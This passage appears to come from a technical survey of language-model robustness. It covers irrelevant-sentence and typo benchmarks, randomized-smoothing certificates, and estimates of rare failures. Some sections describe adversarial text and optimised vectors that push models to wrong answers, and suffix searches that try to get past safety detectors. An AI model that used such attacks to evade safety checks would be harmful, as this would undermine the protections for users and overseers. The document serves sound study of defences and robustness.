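The researchers picked three sentences from the failures that could follow any problem. These were the fact about cats, the advice "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments", and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They added each sentence to 225 problems. R1's error rate was 1.5% without the sentences and 4.5% with them. For a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, the rate rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%.

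The paper's abstract calls this an increase of more than 300%, but tripling a rate is an increase of 200%. More seriously, the higher rates count a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer.

### Three chances to fail

Suppose the sentences have no effect and a model gets each problem wrong with probability *e* on every attempt. The chance of at least one wrong answer in three attempts is then 1 − (1 − *e*)³. The table compares this with the reported results, in percent.

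| Model | Errors without added sentences | Expected in three attempts if the sentences do nothing | Observed with any of the three sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.50 | 4.43 | 4.50 |
| Smaller model trained on R1's outputs | 2.83 | 8.25 | 8.00 |

Repeated sampling alone could explain both combined results, but this calculation assumes that errors are independent. If R1 keeps failing on the same few problems, three attempts would produce at least one failure on fewer than 4.4% of problems, and the added sentences would have to account for the rest of the combined failure rate. It is also unclear how Rajeev and colleagues computed the baseline from their ten runs of each unmodified problem. If the 1.5% already allows for several attempts, the comparison is fairer than it looks.

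The scores for individual sentences are better evidence, because each gives the model only one chance to fail. R1's error rates with the three sentences were 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0 times the baseline, and the smaller model's were 1.94, 1.24 and 1.24 times. If the order matches the paper's list of examples, the middle figures are for the cat sentence. R1 would then have made no more mistakes with the cat sentence than without it, although according to the abstract it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

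On the same assumption, the question about 175 was the sentence that doubled R1's errors. Even this result is fragile, because an increase from 1.5% to 3% on 225 problems is only three or four extra wrong answers per run.

The question about 175 looks like a hint, so it isn't really irrelevant. In one example, R1 calculated a triangle's side as 61. With the question added, it wrote seven times as much, ran into contradictions and settled on 175, reasoning that the problem suggested it. This is a flip, because the correct answer hadn't changed, but it is evidence that R1 gave too much weight to a misleading suggestion. That is a different weakness from losing track of a problem because of a remark about cats.

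The sentences also seemed to make answers longer. With them, 16.2% of R1's responses were more than twice as long as the originals, compared with 9.9% for OpenAI's o1. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much the length varies between repeated runs of an unmodified problem.

According to the Weights & Biases news item *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, a later version of the study used 1,000 GSM8K problems and found some models up to 700% more likely to give a wrong answer. Telling the models to ignore unrelated statements helped somewhat, but training them on known sentences didn't protect them against new ones. The 700% figure means little without a baseline error rate, since it could describe a rise from 0.5% to 4% or from 5% to 40%.

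### Irrelevant passages in economics problems

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested the same idea with a fairer comparison. It gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage (median length 37 words). Every model answered every version five times, and the analysis compared average accuracy. Both versions got the same number of attempts, so repeated sampling can't create a difference between them.

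The passages lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from 58.7% on the unmodified problems. The standard error was 2.7 points, which suggests a true loss of about 7 to 18 points for similar problems and models. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with the passages, and the other model's accuracy barely changed.

This drop is much larger than the 1.5 points R1 lost with the most harmful single sentence, even though nobody searched for the passages. One likely reason is that the economics problems are harder, so more of the models' answers are easy to change. Another is that the passages were designed to look relevant to the problem. They weren't random, so the result doesn't show the typical effect of 37 extra words. Each problem had only two versions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of misleading content from that of extra length.

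Some of the loss may also reflect reasonable judgements about which details matter. Making those judgements is part of solving an economics problem, and a passage that looks relevant might mislead a student too. Akimitsu states that no passage changes the correct answer. The problems are private to keep them out of training data, so other researchers have to request access to check this.

Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as models with no reasoning mode. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but didn't reduce the drop caused by the passage. Models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer in all five runs, while the reasoning models' answers varied, so a single run per problem is a less reliable test of a reasoning model.

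### More time to reason

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning helped models resist added text. They tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini on addition, multiplication and competition maths problems. Each prompt also contained a marked block of text, which the model was told to ignore. The block was meant to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. Adding more text to the block made the attack more likely to succeed, but for any fixed amount of text, the success rate tended toward zero as the model spent longer reasoning.

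The added text's success rate didn't always fall steadily as the model reasoned more. When the text was meant to make the model give seven times the correct answer, it rarely worked if the model did very little reasoning. With more reasoning, the success rate rose and then fell. Zaremba and colleagues think the model initially reasoned too little to follow the misleading pattern.

Several differences could explain why these results differ from Akimitsu's. Zaremba and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning within one model, while Akimitsu compared models that differ in many other ways. The o1 models were also told explicitly which text was irrelevant, so extra reasoning gave them more opportunity to apply that instruction. Nothing in the economics problems marked the passage as irrelevant. Finally, the arithmetic tests counted the added text as successful only when it produced one particular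 wrong answer, whereas Akimitsu counted every wrong answer.

Zaremba and colleagues also replaced the added text with vectors that they optimised directly. No sequence of tokens produces such vectors, so this test covers more inputs than any user could type. With no limit on the vectors' length, a few were enough to succeed almost every time. When the researchers limited each vector to the average length of a real token's vector, more reasoning by the model made the attack less effective, but using enough vectors still worked at the levels of reasoning tested.

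Reasoning helps on average, but not on every problem. At all but the lowest reasoning setting, the added text succeeded more often on the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than on cases where its reasoning was of median length. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops. R1's long answer to the triangle problem looks like an example. An unusually long chain of reasoning may therefore be a reason to trust an answer less.

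## Ordinary typing and formatting noise in frontier models

For people typing questions, the average effect of accidental typos and formatting quirks usually matters more than the worst case. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues measured this effect on two frontier models and six open ones. Random edits lowered accuracy by up to 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and up to 9.3 for GPT-5. However, those figures come from heavy noise and the most harmful type of edit, and some of the loss may come from how the experiment scored answers.

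### Edits that keep the correct answer

The experiment edited the questions in eight standard tests. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. The others are GSM8K, the school maths problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. There were four families of edits:

- Word-level noise includes typos, missing function words such as "of", extra spaces, and words split in two or run together.
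- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o reword the question, by changing its vocabulary, changing its grammar or rewriting it freely.

The word-level settings add much more noise than most people's typing does. The typo function alters each word with a probability of 0.5. The extra-space function adds one to ten spaces after about one character in ten, so a 200-character question would gain roughly 110 spaces.

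Romanou and colleagues count an edit as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to find it. This matches the definition of a flip. They had GPT-5 compare 2,400 edited questions with the originals, and it found only five failures. The edits covered the four kinds of word-level noise most likely to cause trouble. Three experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time. Most failures involved logical or technical terms, such as a split in the phrase "greater than".

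*perturber* used a stricter test, asking a model whether the two versions had the same meaning, and only 74% of its own word-level edits passed. In both checks, the judge also saw the original text, which makes a garbled question easier to understand. A better check would have people answer the noisy questions without seeing the originals.

### Accuracy lost to each kind of edit

The table gives the largest loss within each family, in percentage points, averaged over the six multiple-choice tests.

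| Model | Accuracy on original text (%) | Word-level noise | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level noise lowered the frontier models' scores about as much as the open models' scores. The difference between Claude and GPT-5 is uncertain, because it depends heavily on which tests the average includes. Resampling the six tests gave 95% intervals of 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5.

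These losses are neither purely average-case nor purely worst-case. Write *Y<sub>ij</sub>* = 1 if the model answers question *i* correctly in version *j*, and 0 if not, with version 0 as the original. Leaving aside how the tests are weighted, the reported loss for a family of edits is

$$\max_j\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_{i0}-Y_{ij}\big)$$

This measure averages the loss over questions and then takes the worst type of edit. Claude's 6.5-point loss came from runs of extra spaces. It lost 4.3 points from typos, 4.6 from missing function words, and 0.2 from spaces around punctuation. The average loss over all six types of word-level noise was 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5. A full worst-case measure would choose the worst edit separately for each question, which could make the loss much larger.

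Every type of edit except padding lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points, even adding spaces around punctuation, which hardly affected most other models. A drop this uniform might come from a difference between the runs other than the edits, such as their settings or how the experiment extracted answers. A second run on the original questions would have helped to test this.

On the programming tasks, word-level noise reduced Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied the damaged text into their code, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which can't run. A person can read past the stray spaces, but in code they change the program, so it is debatable whether these edits are harmless.

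### Separating difficult questions from sensitive ones

*Brittlebench* also estimates how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording of questions and how much from their difficulty. Suppose a model answers four questions in four versions each, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Question | Original | Typos | Padding | Paraphrase | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
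| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

Half of the sixteen answers are correct. The variance of a list of zeros and ones with mean *m* is *m*(1 − *m*), so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The law of total variance splits this into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_j[Y_{ij}]\big)}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\operatorname{Var}_j(Y_{ij})\big]}_{\text{wording}}$$

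The variance due to item difficulty is the variance of the last column. The column's entries differ from their mean of 0.5 by 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5, and the average of the squares is 0.125. The variance due to wording is the average of the variances within each row, which are 0 for A and D and 0.25 for B and C. That average is also 0.125, so wording accounts for half of the total variance.

The model still scores exactly 50% on every version, so its average loss is zero, because the changes to B and C cancel out. It answers only question A correctly in all four versions, so its robust accuracy over these versions is 25%. *perturber* gives a real example, in which swapping in easily confused words changed about fifty of each model's answers but left its accuracy almost unchanged.

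Wording accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for Claude and GPT-5. These figures are shares of the variance, so they don't measure how many answers changed. If a model always gets 98 of 100 questions right and gets the other two right in half of their versions, wording accounts for 51% of the variance but affects only 2% of the questions. Romanou and colleagues note that harsher edits would also raise the share.

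### Randomness between runs

Romanou and colleagues ran each model only once on each version of a question. If a model answers the same text differently from one run to the next, their calculation counts that variation as an effect of wording. If a model guessed at random, wording would appear to explain almost all the variation in its answers. The researchers derive a third term for variation between runs, but they can't estimate it from single runs, so they call their wording share an upper bound. The problem is probably smaller for Claude, which they ran at temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness. Variation between runs also affects average losses much less, because random gains and losses tend to cancel.

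Other studies suggest that this randomness can be substantial. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used the same decomposition with repeated runs instead of reworded questions. In comparisons of two models on the same test, randomness in their answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that prompts explained 4% of the variance in one measure of creative output, while repeated runs of the same prompt explained 34%. With only one run per prompt, the prompts could have appeared to explain as much as 38%.

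Randomness may also explain some of the changes in model rankings, since models with nearly equal scores might change places even if the experimenters only reran the original questions. A single type of edit changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. *perturber* describes this as a reversal between two models in 63% of cases. That is a much stronger claim, because six models form fifteen pairs and a swap in any one of them changes the order. The rank correlation with the original order averaged 0.82 for typos and 0.63 for added line breaks. Among six models, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94, so typos had about the same effect as three such swaps.

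### Formatting in older models

Before these experiments, the best-known evidence that formatting matters came from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They changed the layout of each task, such as the punctuation after a label, the capitalization or the spacing, but not its wording. In one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

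Their main measure is the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats tried. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B. A search over 320 formats gave GPT-3.5 a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Like the losses in *Brittlebench*, the spread is calculated by averaging over questions and taking extremes over versions. Trying more formats can increase the spread but cannot reduce it.

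Sclar and colleagues also tested whether accuracy varies smoothly from one format to the next. They took sequences of three formats, each one small change from the one before, and counted how often accuracy rose twice or fell twice. This would happen about half the time if each change moved accuracy up or down at random from its previous value, and a third of the time if the three accuracies were unrelated, because two of the six possible orders steadily rise or fall. It happened in 32.4% of sequences for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for other tasks, about what unrelated accuracies would give. Improving a format one small change at a time may therefore not work well. Most single changes had little effect, however, and at most 24% of them moved accuracy by five points or more.

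### Typos in newer studies

When Zhu and colleagues tested keyboard slips, GPT-5.4, the newest frontier model in these studies, lost 9.3 points with reasoning turned off. With reasoning set to high, it lost 14.7 points, falling from 90.5% to 75.8%. By contrast, Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's loss, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

The GPT-5.4 result uses 100 questions from each of four tests, so the extra loss with reasoning amounts to about 22 answers. The Claude comparison covers more than 80,000 questions, but it used a different model and different noise. These results don't establish whether reasoning helps with typos in general, though typos clearly still reduce accuracy when models reason.

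Some kinds of accidental error seem much less harmful than others. Zhu and colleagues found that adding "um" or "you know" barely changed accuracy. On 100 maths problems, Llama 3.3 70B scored 95% on clean text, 93% with words replaced by similar-sounding ones, 91% with errors typical of scanned text, and 79% with swapped letters.

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 open models on sorting short requests by purpose. Typos reduced accuracy more than swapped words, missing punctuation or lower-case text, and the size of the loss varied widely between models. Qwen2-7B, the most accurate model on clean text, lost nearly nine times as much accuracy as Qwen2.5-7B. That exact ratio may not replicate, because the study made only one random set of edits to 500 texts. Still, good results on clean text are evidently not enough to predict results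 on noisy text. *LANTERN* (2026) likewise found that the effect of noise depends on both the model and the test, and that a few scores rose with noise.

Realistic noise also depends on the language. In Korean, each written block combines several letters, so a wrong keystroke usually changes part of a block. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) simulated these keystrokes and found that accuracy fell steadily in all four models it tested, including the larger ones, as typing errors increased.

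Jev, the model that returns decisions with probabilities, loses the least. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found that it lost 0.7 to 2.2 points on average with typos and mixed noise. Hu and colleagues' search flipped 24.1% of its correct decisions. The two experiments used different measures, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Jev is robust to typical noise but vulnerable to chosen edits.

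### How much of the loss comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are scored. A common method for multiple-choice tests compares the probabilities that a model gives to the listed options, without letting it write an answer. Other methods extract the answer with a fixed rule that can miss a correct answer in an unexpected form, so a model's score can fall when a new prompt changes only how it phrases its answer.

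In one study, seven models took each test with twelve versions of the instructions, and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged their answers. On ARC's harder questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the twelve versions was 28 points with the usual scoring and 0.5 with Gemini as judge. The same change in scoring raised the average correlation between the versions' rankings of the four open models from 0.30 to 0.92.

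Better scoring removed most of the variation in average accuracy, but many individual answers still flipped between right and wrong. When people marked a sample of answers to all six tests, 27% of questions were right in some of the twelve versions and wrong in others, even though the models always chose the most probable token. The experiment varied the instructions rather than adding typos, so it can't show how much of the damage from typos is real.

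In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one irrelevant word, such as "banana", to the end of a question. With answers limited to a single token, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 45.9%. When the models could answer freely, the effects of added words were smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

*Brittlebench* lets models reason before they answer, but it counts a multiple-choice answer only if the letter appears inside a special tag. Some of its lowest scores suggest that models often failed to use the tag. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7% when the prompt included worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, whereas guessing would give about 20% to 25%. The 21.6-point loss in the table comes from the same type of padding without worked examples, so it may partly reflect answers in the wrong format. On the maths problems, Llama 3.3 70B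 scored only 53.8% on the original text, although Zhu and colleagues measured 92% to 95% for the same model in small samples.

Scoring may also have contributed to the frontier models' losses. In their separate analysis of reasoning, Romanou and colleagues left out questions for which they couldn't extract an answer. There, Claude scored 92.0% on the original text without step-by-step reasoning and lost 2.8 points to typos, missing words and extra spaces. In the main results, it started at 78.6% and lost an average of 5.1 points to the same three types of edit. Part of the difference probably comes from weighting, because the separate analysis pools all the questions, which gives more influence to large tests such as MMLU, where Claude lost only about two points to typos. Marking the existing answers by hand would show how much of the remaining difference comes from answers the scoring missed.

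## Turning average behaviour under noise into a worst-case guarantee

The typing experiments measured how models behave under random noise, from which we can normally learn little about the most harmful edit. Randomized smoothing gets a worst-case guarantee from random noise by making the noise part of the system. The system makes many randomly altered copies of each input, runs the model on each copy, and returns the average score or the majority vote. Editing a few words of the input can change the model's answer on any one copy, but it changes the mix of copies only slightly, so the average changes little.

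In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out how to turn average behaviour under noise into a worst-case guarantee for images. Their noise is a small random change to every pixel. Words can't change by a small amount, so the simplest version for text hides some of them at random.

### A bound from masking

Suppose the system replaces each token with a blank marker, called a mask, with probability *b*. Let *f(z)* be the model's score for a masked copy *z*, between 0 and 1, and let *g(x)* be the average score over all masked copies of a text *x*. Now take a second text *x′* of the same length that differs from *x* in *d* tokens, and mask the same positions in both:

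1. With probability *b<sup>d</sup>*, the masks cover all *d* differing tokens. The two copies are then identical, so the model gives them the same score.
2. Otherwise, the copies differ, and their scores differ by at most 1.

The second case has probability 1 − *b<sup>d</sup>*, so

$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le 1 - b^d$$

With *b* = 0.9 and *d* = 2, the average score can change by at most 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. If it is 0.98 on the original text, it is at least 0.79 on every text that differs in two tokens. If the system outputs "yes" whenever the average is above 0.5, no six substitutions can change its answer. With seven, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.46, which is below the threshold.

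This argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so it avoids the layer-by-layer calculations that make Lipschitz certificates for transformers loose. The averaged system has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 − *b* per substituted token, or 0.1 here. With a constant that small, the system can't be confidently right about both "Is 7 a prime number?" and "Is 8 a prime number?".

The guarantee covers only the averaged system. The same model, run once on the unmasked text, may still flip after a single edit.

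Even a 20-token text has about a million masked versions, so the system estimates the average from a sample. The certificate uses a lower confidence limit in place of the true average. For example, if the model gives the same label to all of 1,000 sampled copies, the 99% lower limit on that label's share is 0.995. The certificate therefore has a small, stated chance of being wrong.

### What masking costs

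At *b* = 0.9, the model receives only about one word in ten. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, trained classifiers on masked text and took a majority vote. They certified more than half of AG-News texts against any change to five words, and more than half of SST-2 sentences against any change to two. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, had already used smoothing to certify BERT, but they randomly swapped synonyms instead of masking words, so their guarantee covered only listed synonyms. The guarantee from masking also covers misspellings and unlisted words.

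Zeng and colleagues' certificates are slightly less strict than the bound above because they multiply the largest possible change by the chance that the model gives the original label when at least one changed word is visible. That chance depends on which words an attacker changes. *MaskPure* (2024) follows their approach but replaces this chance with the model's average score on the original text. A model may do better than average when the most important words are visible, so the substitute can be too low for the words an attacker would choose.

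News topic classification stays fairly accurate under heavy masking. *MaskPure* reports that, for Zeng and colleagues' method on AG-News, raising the share of masked words from 40% to 90% lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 91.1% and raised the median number of word changes the method could certify from one to five. Accuracy fell further on film reviews in *CERT-ED* (2024). An ordinary model labelled 93.47% of IMDB reviews correctly, but accuracy dropped to 86.87% with 90% of the words masked and to 50.00%, no better than guessing, with 95% masked.

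### Deleting words instead

A stray space can split one word into two and shift every later word by one position. The masking bound doesn't cover this, because it compares texts of equal length. *CERT-ED* and *AdaptDel* cover insertions and deletions by deleting random words instead of masking them.

Suppose the system deletes each word with probability 0.9, and someone inserts one new word. The system deletes the new word in 90% of copies, and those copies have the same distribution as copies of the original text. An original score of 0.98 therefore can't fall below 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882. Similar arguments cover deleted and replaced words. At the highest rate, deletion also reduced accuracy less than masking did. With 95% of the words deleted, *CERT-ED* labelled 85.58% of IMDB reviews correctly, with a median certified radius of three words.

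*AdaptDel* deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts, which can usually spare more of them. This increased the mean certified radius by over 50% on average and reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points. Its headline result is that the median certified neighbourhood contains up to 10³⁰ times as many texts. That corresponds to only roughly four more edits, because each extra edit multiplies the number of texts by about 10⁷ in the IMDB results.

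### Packing a knapsack

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked a more general question: how low could the average score on an edited text be if we know only the average on the original? They turned this into a knapsack problem, a standard puzzle about packing items with different weights and values.

Each possible noisy copy has one probability of being drawn from the original text and another of being drawn from the edited text. The worst model that fits the known average on the original text is the one with the lowest average score on the edited text. To find it, we choose which copies the model scores as 1, starting with those whose probability under the edited text is lowest relative to their probability under the original. We stop when the chosen copies' probabilities under the original text add up to the known average.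 If including the last copy in full would exceed that average, we give it a fractional score.

In the masking example, with *b* = 0.9 and two changed tokens, the copies of the original text fall into two groups:

| Copies of the original text | Weight | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the two tokens is visible | 0.19 | 0 |
| Both tokens are masked | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The edited text can never produce a copy from the first group, because the original tokens are no longer there. The knapsack has to hold a weight of 0.98. The first group supplies 0.19 of that weight and adds nothing to the edited text's score. The other 0.79 has to come from the second group, which adds 0.79 to the score. This is the same limit as before, but the calculation also shows that this limit can't be improved without more information about the model, since a model that scored the copies this way would reach it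 exactly.

The method also works for noise that replaces tokens with random ones, but it then has more groups to sort, because a random replacement can match the edited token by chance. For the same average score and noise rate, random replacement gives certificates at least as good as those from masking, though the difference is usually negligible with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

### Certified safety detectors

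Chen and colleagues applied the method to safety detectors, which are language models prompted to label a request as safe or unsafe. Their system alters each token with probability 0.1, has a second model repair the text, and passes the result to the detector. They tested 50 harmful requests, using a million noisy copies of each. The table shows the average number of token substitutions that the certificates covered.

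| Detector | Masked tokens | Randomly replaced tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

A radius of two tokens is respectable for such short requests. Chen and colleagues marked the key tokens in each request and estimated that, on average, only 2.12 substitutions were possible before someone could remove the harmful meaning. With more substitutions, the correct label may change. When GPT-4o repaired masked text for the Llama-3-8B detector, the average radius was 2.76, which is above that limit. The repair model can reconstruct a harmful-looking request after the harmful words have gone, so some of these certificates may guarantee a wrong answer.

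The results depend on an extremely low alarm threshold. The averaged detector flags a request if its average score is above 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, or about one noisy copy in 22,000. With so little masking, the bound falls very quickly. If the detector flags 99.9% of the copies of a request, the guarantee after two substitutions is 0.999 − 0.99 = 0.009, so the detector will still flag at least 0.9% of copies. That is far above the threshold but much too low for a majority vote. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the radii for six combinations of detector and noise with a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5, the average radius fell to zero.

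A low threshold is practical only if harmless requests almost never trigger the detector, even when noisy. Chen and colleagues set the threshold using harmless prompts. If the detector flags none of 100,000 noisy copies of a prompt, its true flag rate for that prompt is below 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ with 99% confidence. But they didn't check the threshold on a separate set of prompts, so the false alarm rate on other harmless requests is unknown. Clearing one harmless request with that confidence would take 100,000 runs, which gives an idea of the compute needed in use.

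Heavier masking would make the bound fall more slowly, but it hides the words that make a request harmful. For the Llama-3-8B detector, raising the masking rate from 10% to 50% reduced the average radius from 1.82 to 0.94, and raising it to 90% reduced the radius to 0.12. A short request may have only two or three words that make it harmful, whereas a news item has many words that indicate its topic.

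The certified radius for Llama-3-8B was much larger, at 6.41 substitutions, in a restricted setting meant to resemble text added at the end of a request. The system left the first ten tokens unchanged, added 20 copies of a padding string at the end, and randomly replaced a quarter of the tokens after the first ten. The certificate covers substitutions only among those later tokens. It doesn't cover insertions, because they would change the length.

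### How far apart the bounds can lie

Even a detector that flagged every noisy copy could not get a masking certificate for more than seven substitutions in this setting, because 0.25⁸ is below the alarm threshold. The average masking radius was 6.57, close to this limit.

Searches for damaging 20-token suffixes gave far more favourable results. With Llama-3-8B, the systems still refused 82% of harmful requests with random replacement and 80% with masking. Taken at face value, the share of requests robust to 20 changed tokens could be anywhere from 0%, the most the masking certificate can guarantee, to about 80%.

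Chen and colleagues warn that the two measurements aren't directly comparable. The certificate covers a detector's average score over all noisy copies. The search tested complete chat systems that answered from a single noisy copy, and counted replies containing certain phrases as refusals. The comparison illustrates how wide the gap can be, but the two results aren't valid bounds on the same quantity.

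The true figure is probably well below 80%. Stronger search reduced measured robustness to nearly zero for most of the tested systems that don't use random noise. Noise makes it hard for a search to improve, because the same edit can seem helpful on one run and useless on the next. Chen and colleagues also point out that 20 tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one. A detector should change its answer in those cases, so they wouldn't count as flips.

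### From labels to generated text

A vote needs a small set of possible answers. If each distinct reply from a chat model counted as a separate answer, two replies that differed by a comma would split the vote, and there might be no majority. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having another model sort the replies. That model can label them harmful or harmless, match them to a fixed list of robot commands, or group those that mean the same.

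The sorting model can make mistakes, so Seferis and colleagues derived a correction. If it labels a share *q* of replies harmless and makes errors at a rate ε in both directions, the true share is

$$p = \frac{q - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

If the measured share *q* is 0.9 and the error rate ε is 0.05, the true share is 0.944. They conclude that the measured share is a safe lower limit on the true share whenever the measured share is above a half and the error rate is below a half. This assumes that the sorting model misclassifies harmful and harmless replies at the same rate. If it passed 5% of harmful replies but never rejected a harmless one, a measured share of 0.9 would mean a true share of only 0.895.

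Their system adds noise only to the image that accompanies a question, and they leave character and word changes for future work. *CluCERT* (2025) alters the text, replacing random words with similar ones, but its certificate is for a class label.

Chen and colleagues also describe, but didn't test, a version for generated text, in which a judge scores each reply as safe or unsafe and the certificate gives a lower limit on the share of safe replies. Their bound would be far too weak to be useful here, because it would guarantee only that at least one reply in 22,000 is safe. The same bound can be useful for a detector, which can raise an alarm when it flags one copy in 22,000.

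## Estimating rare failures from ordinary samples

Smoothing gives a worst-case guarantee only for a system that adds the noise itself. For an ordinary model, random tests can still show how often it fails if failures are common enough to appear in the sample. Several newer methods aim to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear. Some measure how close the model comes to failing and extrapolate. Others deliberately oversample failures and then correct the estimate for the oversampling.

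### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Supporting a claim that a model fails at most once in 100,000 inputs takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. A model whose true failure rate is exactly one in 100,000 meets the claim, but it has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 trials. To have a 90% chance of no failures, a model would need a true failure rate of about one in 2.8 million.

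The trials also have to be independent draws from the inputs the claim covers. A tester could reach 300,000 trials by trying 300 random typos on each of 1,000 questions, but the sample would still contain only 1,000 questions. If one question in 2,000 fails under almost any typo, the true failure rate is about 50 times the claimed one, yet the test has a 61% chance of including no such question.

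### Between the average and the worst case

*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) defines average-case robustness as the probability that random noise leaves an input's label unchanged, and relates it to worst-case robustness, which an input has exactly when that probability is 1. In the earlier example of a text with 10,000 equally likely neighbours, one of which flips the label, the probability is 0.9999.

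One compromise is to allow a small share of flips. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) count an input as a failure only if more than a share ρ of random changes to it cause an error. With ρ at 1%, the text above passes. The same text fails if the change that causes the error is a typo that makes up 5% of real typos and the tester draws typos at their real frequencies.

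Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, define a whole range of measures running from the mean to the maximum. If ℓ(*x′*) is the model's loss on a neighbour *x′*, drawn from the distribution *Π*, the measure is

$$\|\ell\|_q = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \Pi}\big[\ell(x')^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

At *q* = 1 this is the average loss. Raising losses to a higher power gives the large ones more weight, and as *q* grows the measure approaches the largest loss. Suppose 9,999 neighbours have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 10:

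| *q* | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | 0.10 | 0.14 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 9.1 | 10 |

If we record only flips, the measure is just the flip rate raised to the power 1/*q*, so it adds no information. Robey and colleagues also object that *q* is hard to interpret. Unlike a tolerance of 1%, *q* = 10 has no obvious meaning as a requirement on a model.

Estimating the measure at high *q* is hard for the same reason as finding the maximum. A random sample will usually miss the bad neighbour, and the estimate is then 0.1 for every *q*. Rice and colleagues therefore start with ordinary random changes and gradually shift the sampling toward changes with a higher loss. For an ordinary image classifier at *q* = 1,000, plain sampling gave an estimate of 1.2 and their method gave 5.0. Plain sampling tends to underestimate the measure at high *q*, so 5.0 is probably closer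 to the true value. A direct search for the worst changes found an average loss of 18.1.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A test with no failures can still contain near misses. A chat model might refuse a harmful request every time a tester tries it, yet have a one-in-a-million chance of complying. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast how a model will behave on many more queries than anyone has tested. Their method has four steps:

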